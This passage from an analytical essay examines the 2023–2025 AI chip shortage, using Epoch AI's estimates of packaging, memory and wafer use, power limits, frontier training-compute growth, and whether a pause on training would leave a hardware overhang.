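Epoch AI's forecast left open whether anyone would keep paying for so many chips, and investors began to doubt that anyone would in January 2025, after the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released a model called R1. DeepSeek said R1 could match products from Google and OpenAI at a fraction of the price. The company had no access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing $593 billion of its market value, a one-day record for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025).

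Some investors feared that big technology companies would now buy fewer of Nvidia's best chips (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek said it had spent roughly $6 million on its model, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI in a single year. The comparison was misleading, since US executives and analysts took the $6 million to cover only computing power, not other development costs (Soni and Sophia, *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*).

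Whether more efficient AI means fewer chips depends on how much more people use it. If each chatbot answer takes a tenth of the computing it used to, the industry needs more chips only if customers ask for more than ten times as many answers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected "exponentially more demand," and Google's Sundar Pichai also thought DeepSeek would add to demand. In April, TSMC's C. C. Wei argued that more efficient models would lead to wider use and so require more silicon, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q1*. All three run companies that sell computing or chips, so what buyers spent is better evidence.

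Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a combined $246 billion on capital investment in 2024. Within two weeks of the crash, their forecasts for 2025 added up to more than $320 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Nadella had confirmed Microsoft's share before the crash, but Amazon and Alphabet announced theirs afterward, even though shareholders were punishing companies for heavy spending. Alphabet and Microsoft each lost about $200 billion in market value after reporting disappointing cloud growth and steep increases in capital spending.

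Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January that the company's capital spending would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting in July. But by the autumn, spending across the industry was growing faster. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $78 billion in one quarter, 89 percent more than a year earlier, and all three raised their forecasts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025).

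In China, DeepSeek's success led to more chip orders almost immediately. *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) cited a Reuters report that Chinese companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's H20 to meet demand for DeepSeek's models. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their orders significantly, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. A notice in the name of H3C, a Chinese server maker, warned that its H20 stock was nearly gone, though H3C later denied issuing it. Some buyers may also have been stocking up in case Washington banned the chip, which it soon restricted.

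In April, Wei told investors that TSMC still expected its AI accelerator revenue to double in 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC isn't worried about Trump's trade uncertainty* (2025). TSMC seems to have missed that target. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of the year's $122 billion revenue, which would be about $21 billion to $23 billion. An analyst had recalled a mid-teens percentage for 2024, or around $13.5 billion. On these rounded numbers, AI accelerator revenue grew by 55 to 70 percent.

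Wei's remarks suggest that weak demand did not cause the shortfall. On TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), in October, he said that AI demand was stronger than he had thought three months earlier, and that capacity was "very tight" at both the front end (making wafers) and the back end (packaging them). The restrictions on the H20 may also have cost TSMC some revenue.

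### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

Wei did not say which part of the process was tightest. Epoch AI tried to find out by estimating how much of each component went into AI chips. By its count, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers.

Epoch AI infers how many chips each company sold using revenue, estimated prices and assumptions about product mix. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts in inventory, because unsold chips also used packaging capacity. It then estimates the components these chips required from each design's dimensions, memory and expected yields. For packaging, it divides the number of chips by the number of good packages per wafer to get the number of wafers.

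The shares differ so much because the supply of CoWoS wafers was much smaller than the supply of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers were available for 2025's chips, compared with 3.2 million to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers. A million B200s need similar numbers of each. With about 17 packages per wafer and a 95 percent packaging yield, they need about 62,000 CoWoS wafers. They also need two million good logic dies, plus extras for the packages that fail. If a logic wafer has sixty dies and 65 percent of them work, that takes about 54,000 wafers. A million B200s would therefore use about a tenth of the packaging supply and less than 2 percent of the logic supply.

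These supply figures cover the months when suppliers made the parts, not when customers bought the chips. Epoch AI counts logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and uses a window about eight weeks later for packaging and memory. The choice of window matters a lot when capacity is growing fast. The same capacity estimates show that TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in calendar 2025, and dividing by that larger number would lower the designers' share.

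Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a low, a middle and a high value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every input and recalculates the shares. Epoch AI reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. The simulation picks each input independently, so if several estimates are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger than this range.

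Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a quarter-by-quarter version of the model, with different timing and a different treatment of inventory. Its shares are slightly lower.

| Component | Share in the annual study | Share in the quarterly model | What counts as supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | Estimated capacity of TSMC's lines |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | about 90% | Estimated sales by memory makers |
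| Advanced logic | about 12% | about 10% | Estimated wafers sold |

Epoch AI acknowledges that companies do not publish how many accelerators they sell or what is in their inventories, and that it has to estimate many chip specifications, including yields. It leaves out parts that Google's and Amazon's suppliers were holding, so it probably understates those two companies' use. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI advises readers to trust the annual totals more than the figures for any single quarter.

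Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JPMorgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, with 81,000 from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JPMorgan, though JPMorgan's number covers everything that Broadcom, Google's design partner, had packaged. Some of the outside estimates come from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which also supplied Epoch AI's capacity figures, so they are not fully independent checks.

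TSMC's accounts provide a more independent check on Epoch AI's estimate that the four designers' spending on CoWoS rose by $4.3 billion. Packaging and testing brought in about 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, an increase of about $5 billion. The two figures cover somewhat different things, but they are close enough to suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is roughly the right size.

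### A high share is not a shortage

A high AI share of CoWoS and HBM use does not by itself show that either component was scarce. AI chips would account for most of both even in a glut, because few other products use them, just as schools buy nearly every school bus even when the bus factories are half idle. Evidence of scarcity must also show that the component's factories were full and that buyers wanted more.

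Epoch AI's CoWoS figure is partly evidence that packaging factories were full, because it compares use with capacity, and idle lines would lower it. Its HBM figure compares purchases with sales, so it doesn't show whether memory factories were full. Similarly, for the logic figure, if AI chips used 12 percent of the wafers that TSMC and its rivals sold, that share doesn't show whether those companies could have made more.

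A share can also rise because another customer has left the market. At the end of 2024, Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them 7 million stacks in December. The four American designers' share of HBM rose from about 64 percent that quarter to about 85 percent the next, but their purchases rose only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Much of the increase in their share came from the loss of Chinese buyers, which, if anything, made memory easier for everyone else to get.

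Some of the packaging and memory capacity went into chips that Nvidia couldn't sell at the time. US export restrictions in April 2025 left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, it also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year, probably for Chinese customers.

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Lines that full strongly suggest scarcity, especially since TSMC was planning to double its capacity again in 2025, as Chen and Li reported in *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom*. Cloud companies, which normally deal with Nvidia or another chip designer, were also asking TSMC directly for capacity.

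From April to December, Epoch AI puts the share at only 83 to 86 percent, yet in October Wei said TSMC was still working to narrow the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS. Both could be right if the unused capacity was in CoWoS-S, the older type of packaging. Epoch AI cites reports that stocks were building up there while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed scarce. The remaining capacity may also have gone to smaller chip designers. Or some of it may not have existed yet, because Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's capacity grew in a straight line between one December and the next.

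The evidence for a memory shortage in 2025 is weaker. According to Epoch AI, SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, but memory makers usually sell their HBM in advance. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, but much of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip. The best evidence is from a few months later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines that print the circuits. Customers would be unlikely to make such offers if they could already get all the memory they needed.

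Epoch AI says that leading-edge logic factories were also heavily used, but it calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers could outbid makers of phones and computers for wafers. They could have afforded to do so. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $7 billion on logic in 2025, so paying twice as much per wafer would have cost another $7 billion, or about 2 percent of the $320 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend.

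The same comparison is evidence that the buyers were not limited by their overall budgets. In 2025 the four designers spent about $52 billion on all the components in their chips, including memory and packaging. Some of the four buyers' $320 billion went to land, warehouses and Nvidia's profits, and some of the chips went to other customers. Still, the four buyers could have paid much higher component prices if that had brought them more chips.

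### Packaging outgrows memory

Epoch AI takes TSMC's CoWoS capacity from analysts' estimates for the end of each year. The growth figures in the table come from the midpoints.

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers per month | Midpoint | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | n/a |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |

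Capacity thus grew almost fivefold in two years. The estimates are too rough to tell whether TSMC met its goal of doubling in 2025, since capacity could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 2.1. Either way, TSMC added more packaging capacity in 2025 than it had in total at the end of 2023.

The number of chips grew much more slowly than that, because the chips got bigger. Suppose TSMC had used all its capacity for H100s at the end of 2024 and all of it for B200s a year later. Monthly capacity would have risen 9 percent, from about 1.09 million packages to 1.19 million. But each B200 has two logic dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, so the number of dies would have grown by a factor of 2.2 and the amount of memory by a factor of 2.6. Counting chips would have missed nearly all of that growth, as well as any improvement in the dies themselves, which can be as large as the one between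 the A100 and the H100.

The actual increase in memory per chip was more gradual. By the end of 2024, most of the chips Nvidia sold were H200s, which already had 141 gigabytes. A year later, 63 percent were B300s, a version of Blackwell with 288 gigabytes.

The extra memory on each chip helps explain why the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory. If a B300 takes up as much room as a B200, a CoWoS wafer of B300s needs about 4,900 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 4,100 for a wafer of H200s. TSMC was also adding packaging lines, which increased the demand for memory further. Global HBM supply almost doubled by value, from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, and its share of the market rose from 46 to 69 percent. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were taking about 97 percent of all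 HBM. That estimate is sensitive to how Epoch AI treats Nvidia's inventory, but the shift to memory as the bottleneck is what the minimum rule would predict when packaging grows faster than memory supply.

### Chips with nowhere to plug them in

By the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's complaint had shifted to electricity. In October, Nadella discussed a possible surplus of computing capacity within two or three years on a podcast with Sam Altman. He said the biggest issue was "not a compute glut, but it's power," and whether companies could finish data centers fast enough near a power supply, as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reported. A company that couldn't, he said, might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in."

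Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said he had no shortage of chips but lacked "warm shells," meaning buildings that already have power and everything else that servers need. He raised the possibility of chips sitting in inventory, then called it "my problem today," but didn't say how many chips were waiting. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* presented that possibility as a statement about Microsoft's own stock.

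Earlier in the year, executives had complained about chips or about capacity in general. Altman said in February that OpenAI was "out of GPUs," and Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said in March that Oracle was turning customers away or asking them to wait, according to a list of such remarks in *Hello, Claude?* (Tunguz, 2026). Altman seems to have been describing a chip shortage. Catz could have meant that Oracle lacked chips or that it lacked somewhere to put them, since a cloud company would turn customers away in both cases.

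A shortage of buildings is plausible because they usually take longer to build than chips take to make. A company that underestimated its 2025 needs in 2023 could still order more chips in time, but would have had much more trouble adding a building.

Nvidia's 2025 chips also needed a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers that year, enough for TSMC to finish about 6 million chips if every package were the size of a B200. A B200 has twice as much silicon as an H100, but even if each chip needed only the H100's 1,700 watts, running them all would take about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

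Power can be the limit for one company while chips are the limit for the industry, because each company can run only as many chips as it has powered places for:

chips in use = sum over all companies of min(chips owned, powered places)

Suppose the industry makes 100,000 accelerators. Company A receives 40,000 but has powered data center space for only 30,000, so it leaves 10,000 in a warehouse and truthfully says that power is its problem. Company B receives 60,000 but has space for 80,000, and it truthfully says that it can't get enough chips. Together they have space for 110,000, so the industry as a whole is short of chips, even though only 90,000 are running. Company A could put its spare chips to work by selling them to Company B or renting space in Company B's data centers.

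If Company B has only 50,000 places, the industry has 80,000 places for 100,000 chips, and both companies have chips in storage. More packaging capacity in Taiwan would then only add to those stored chips.

Microsoft's position was like Company A's. It was already renting from CoreWeave, which gave it powered buildings as well as chips. Nvidia says it passes over customers whose data centers aren't ready, which should also have limited the mismatch but evidently didn't prevent it.

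Evidence from October 2025 suggests, though not conclusively, that power was not the limit for the whole industry. TSMC was struggling to keep up with orders that month, when Nadella made his remarks. If power had been short everywhere, buyers with full warehouses would have had reason to postpone orders, and TSMC's packaging lines should have had room. But chips ordered in October would not arrive until the following spring, so the orders show only that buyers expected to have power by then. H100 rents were also at their lowest that October, although a general shortage of powered places should have raised the rent for chips that were already plugged in. Some owners, though, may have been willing to accept low rents for old chips until they could replace them with new ones.

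Wei looked into whether power was scarcer than chips before committing TSMC to $52 billion to $56 billion of capital spending for 2026. In January 2026 he said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. When an analyst asked about electricity, he said he had asked a cloud company the same question. The company told him that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and Wei said it was "so far, so good."

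Cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more factories, so they had a reason to play down other obstacles. Planning five or six years ahead also helps only if the plans are large enough, and nobody in 2020 had foreseen ChatGPT. Still, Wei had a lot to lose by believing them, because TSMC would be left with empty factories if they were wrong.

SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists both CoWoS packaging and data center power among the constraints that had held the industry back since ChatGPT's release, before a shortage of silicon became the larger constraint. The evidence points most strongly to packaging as the limit at the start of 2025, and memory was the most likely limit by the end of the year. A lack of power clearly held back Microsoft, but it is hard to say how much computing the industry lost this way without figures for the chips that Microsoft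 and other companies had in storage.

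## Frontier training runs during the shortage, and how much hardware stood unused

The largest AI training runs kept growing through the shortage, although they seem to have fallen behind the trend in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range fourfold to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in all.

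Chip supply grew fastest in 2023, the year when buyers complained most. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, when the H100 took over from the A100, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since then, the largest training runs have grown about twice as fast as chip sales.

A single growth rate for six years doesn't show whether one year was slow, so it helps to check individual models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2024. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, eleven months behind that pace. Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth would have reached that level in March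 2025, so the delay had shrunk to four months.

Some of this delay may be an illusion, because GPT-4 set a record for training compute and growth measured from a record looks slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Figures for 2026 are mostly guesses. One rough outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 65 times GPT-4, which implies that training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year since March 2023. That is below the trend, but the estimate is too rough to prove a slowdown.

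A lack of chips could explain a delay of some months. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, and an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. A run with five times as much computing as GPT-4's, over the same number of days, would have needed about 42,000 H100s. CoreWeave added fewer GPUs than that in all of 2023, but Omdia estimates that Meta received more than three times that number in one quarter. The biggest companies probably had enough chips for such a run by early 2024, if they were willing to take them from other work and could connect them.

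Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months of 2024. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said "that compute was not available as part of one cluster," as quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. OpenAI had to split the run across several clusters and change how its software tracked the run's state. A shortage of large connected sites can therefore delay a training run even when a company has enough chips in total.

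### The best models stayed small

The models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied training compute by about 56 over that period. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that no model was notably larger than GPT-4 and used all the latest techniques until late 2025.

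OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, partly because developers had found a better way to use post-training. They used to spend about 100 times as much computing on pre-training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, as on the post-training that follows. Around September 2024 they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through problems at length. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could then get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

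The new method let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less computing, but OpenAI could also have applied it to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and more computing for experiments than OpenAI could spare, with competitors close behind. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If OpenAI had kept to its usual hundredfold increase in training compute between generations, GPT-5 would have needed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would probably have occupied half of those GPUs for three months. Josh You said that this "would be pretty irresponsible," because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve users and run experiments.

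The shortage probably delayed the largest runs by months, and OpenAI's choices suggest that it also kept the best models smaller than they might have been. It did more harm to product launches, experiments and smaller buyers, because a company short of chips can protect one important run by cutting back elsewhere. Even Nvidia's research teams felt the shortage. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team that builds the company's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that one of his main jobs was finding more computing power for his researchers, and that Huang would sometimes tell him the GPUs he wanted "are sold."

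### One cluster and a year's output

Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in 122 days, had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s that year. One leading cluster therefore took 5 to 10 percent of a year's output:

100,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 5 percent

100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 percent

The output estimate looks low. Nvidia's data center revenue from February 2024 to January 2025 was about $115 billion, including $11 billion from Blackwell. If accelerators made up 80 to 85 percent of the rest, and if chips for China were around 15 percent of sales, as Epoch AI estimates, then Nvidia sold $71 billion to $75 billion of H100s and H200s outside China. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, that is 1.8 to 3.8 million chips, of which Colossus accounted for only 3 to 6 percent. Heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* cites an Omdia estimate that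 Microsoft alone bought 485,000 chips of this generation in 2024, enough for almost five clusters the size of Colossus.

The industry's total output did not stop xAI from building the largest cluster in the world. xAI needed money, a building with power and a good place in Nvidia's queue, and a rival with all three could have done the same. But by Epoch AI's figures, a cluster ten times as large would have taken between half and all of the year's H100s, and no seller would have allocated that many to one customer.

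The largest cluster can't grow faster than chip production forever. If it took 5 to 10 percent of annual output and grew fivefold a year while output grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100 percent in three to four years. Actual growth has been slower. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little over threefold a year. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

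### How training can outgrow a lab's supply of chips

A lab's largest training run depends on more than how many chips it has:

training compute = chips × share of chips in the run × length of the run × useful speed per chip

The lab can raise the second factor by taking chips from other work. In 2024 OpenAI had plenty of room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion that year on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. Only about $500 million of the research money, or about 7 percent of all its computing spending, paid for the final training runs of models it released.

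The rest of the research money went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for training other models) and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs took about 23 percent of research computing at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI could therefore have freed more chips for a big run by taking them from experiments than by taking them from serving users.

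OpenAI's spending on computing rose 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that labs might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their computing. The table shows what happens if a lab starts at OpenAI's 7 percent share, its total computing grows 2.2-fold a year, and the length of the run stays the same.

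| Year | Total computing | Training compute | Share of the total that training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 25 | 38% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 125 | 86% |
| 4 | 23.4 | 625 | 196% |

In the fourth year the lab would need almost twice as much computing as it has. From then on, the computing used for training can grow only as fast as the lab's total. A real lab would reach this limit earlier, because it also needs computing for experiments to find out what to train and for serving the users who pay for the chips. Training also takes up a larger share of the chips during a run than it does over the whole year. A run that occupies half of a lab's chips for three months uses only an eighth of its computing for the year.

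Spending understates how fast OpenAI's computing grew, because newer chips do more for each dollar. The power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fourfold growth a year. If that continues, training compute can grow fivefold a year with training's share rising by only a quarter annually, and that share would take more than eight years to go from 7 percent to half.

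But OpenAI could grow that fast only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of that year. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years, and after that they can't grow much faster than the total.

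According to Epoch AI, research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, as the company served around a billion users. A lab that moves computing from serving users back to training gets a bigger training run but gives up revenue, which makes it harder to pay for the next one.

Labs have also made their runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027.

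### What people mean by overhang

Chips that a lab could move into training are one kind of hardware overhang. People have used the term for quite different things:

- The world already has enough hardware for human-level AI.
- Developers could quickly make the largest training runs much bigger.
- Developers are one or a few easily found ideas away from building human-level AI with less computing than the largest runs so far.
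- The first human-level AI could become much more capable on the same hardware by improving its own algorithms.
- Running a model is cheap compared with training it, so whoever trains one can immediately run a great many copies. AI Impacts carries a comment noting that this use has become less common.

The first meaning isn't much use by itself because the hardware required depends on the method, and with good enough algorithms a small amount might do. The second meaning is closest to the one used here, and it can be checked against chip supplies.

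In April 2023 there seemed to be a huge overhang in this second sense. The final training run of a large language model cost around $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. They could have paid for a run thousands of times larger if money were the only limit. The objection at the time was that nobody can just go out and spend $1 billion on computing, and the H100 shortage shows why. Nvidia sold an estimated 950,000 to 2 million H100s in its 2024 fiscal year, based on its revenue. If GPT-4 needed the equivalent of 8,300 H100s, those chips could have supported a run 110 to 240 times as large in the same number of days. A company would have had to buy all of them, wait for the last deliveries and find enough electricity to run them at once.

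### Would hardware pile up during a pause?

The overhang matters in arguments about whether governments should pause the largest training runs. If hardware and methods kept improving during a pause, the first run afterward might be so much larger that AI would improve abruptly.

One argument is that the shortage makes a jump after a pause unlikely. When customers wait months for chips, there is no store of unused hardware. And if chipmakers expanded too cautiously to meet demand during a boom, they would probably be even more cautious after a pause took away their most eager customers. They would build fewer factories and spend less on new designs, so there would be little extra hardware when the pause ended.

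The reply is that the shortage may have come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that Nvidia would keep improving its chips during a pause, for gamers and for companies that run existing models. If a pause lasts three years and Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each providing four times as much computing per dollar as the last, a dollar will buy 64 times as much computing by the end. If algorithms improve as much, the combined gain is 4,096-fold. If developers are also willing to double their spending each year, it is about 32,000-fold.

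The 64-fold hardware gain in this estimate is much too high for AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, or 3.3-fold in three years. Replacing 64 with 3.3 reduces the total increase from 32,000-fold to about 1,700-fold, and most of what remains comes from an assumption about algorithms. Hardware and spending together would give a 26-fold increase. Without a pause, fivefold annual growth would have made the largest run 125 times bigger over the same three years. The largest run after the pause would still be smaller than without one, but the 26-fold increase could come all at once.

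Whether even that much hardware would accumulate depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from the runs that a pause would stop. Those runs directly account for very little of it. The five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If each spent 7 percent of its share on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs took less than 4 percent of the world's total. A cap on the largest runs would leave nearly all other uses in place, at least at first, so the reply seems stronger on this point. But many companies buy chips because they expect models to keep getting better. If they stopped expecting that, orders could fall by far more than 4 percent, and chipmakers would cut back, as the first argument predicts.

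### Where a reserve could come from

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running. That would leave 4 to 8 million, or 20 to 40 percent, not yet in use. Epoch AI based its estimate on the assumption that chips go into use three to six months after their sale, not on a count of idle chips. When sales grow this fast, even a short delay leaves a large fraction of the stock uninstalled. Most of these chips were presumably on their way to a data center or waiting to be installed. Some may have been sitting in warehouses for lack of power, but the estimate doesn't show how many.

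Chips already at work on something else were a larger reserve. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five biggest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

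The other 6 to 10 million in operation ran smaller developers' models, recommended videos and advertisements, or worked for other cloud customers. A frontier lab could rent some of them by outbidding whoever was using them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

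A lab can more easily divert the chips that serve its own users. If OpenAI had stopped serving users in 2025, it could have roughly doubled its research computing, but only once, and the chips were not all in one place. At the end of 2025, the largest data center in the world had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, about a quarter of OpenAI's total. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the site could complete that many every month. A developer who found a way to build a much better model at GPT-4's scale could therefore have trained it almost immediately, but the largest run in history would have required the developer to give up nearly all other uses of its chips.

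Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so in principle AI companies could have bought about eight times as many by buying those used for products such as phones and computers. But the extra logic dies would have been useless without more HBM and CoWoS capacity, and AI chips already used most of both. The wafer capacity also could not have been put to use immediately, because even a chip designer with plenty of memory would have had to wait about half a year for finished accelerators.

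Over several years, the capacity to make other chips matters more. Steve Newman makes this capacity central to his argument in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026). Before ChatGPT, he writes, the semiconductor industry was already enormous and made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, while vast quantities of text and most office work were already on computers. AI companies could grow very quickly by redirecting what existed. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate for the whole period would give only about 170-fold growth by May 2026, so both figures can be right only if growth was much faster in the early years.

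Newman thinks this overhang is running out. Demand has grown faster than supply, largely because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. He cites a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, and a rough calculation supports that date. If AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. If wafer use rises at the same rate and total wafer output doesn't change, AI's share rises from 12 percent in 2025 to 100 percent in about four years. New factories would push the date back.

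His account fits logic wafers better than HBM and CoWoS, which were already scarce in 2023 and had few other customers to take capacity from. His overhang also isn't quite the same as unused hardware, because factories that can change what they make over several years don't allow a sudden jump in one lab's computing power.

Labs also underestimated how much computing they would need. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that frontier labs feared they had spent too little on computing, either because they had not expected demand to grow so fast or because they had failed to secure power, chips or data centers in time. Some of the shortfall therefore resulted from earlier spending decisions, though more money could no longer fix it quickly.

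Better algorithms are the one source of further progress that needs no new chips, so a chip shortage can't rule it out. The clearest example is the reasoning methods of 2024. If Epoch AI is right that they cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold, they helped a lab with a fixed number of chips as much as a cluster ten times larger would have. Smaller improvements also add up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

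Labs can quickly use up the gains from a new method such as reasoning training. By one estimate, they were increasing the computing used for it tenfold every four months. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected that pace to last not much more than a year, because post-training would soon cost as much as pre-training. Labs also need chips to find new methods. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research in 2024 as on its final training runs, so a shortage that limits experiments probably slows the search for better algorithms. Nobody can measure in advance how much an undiscovered method will help, but if AI does improve abruptly on existing hardware, a new method is a more likely cause than a store of unused chips.

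## Why chipmakers did not build more sooner

There would have been more H100s in 2023 if TSMC and the memory makers had spent more on factories in 2021 and 2022, or if their customers had paid them to do so. On this view, the shortage was a spending limit that looked like a factory limit only because the spending decisions came years earlier. Most accounts of the shortage instead take factory capacity as given. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which a panel of experts wrote for governments, named GPU production as a bottleneck for AI and described a supply chain that is complex and hard to expand.

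### The case for blaming money

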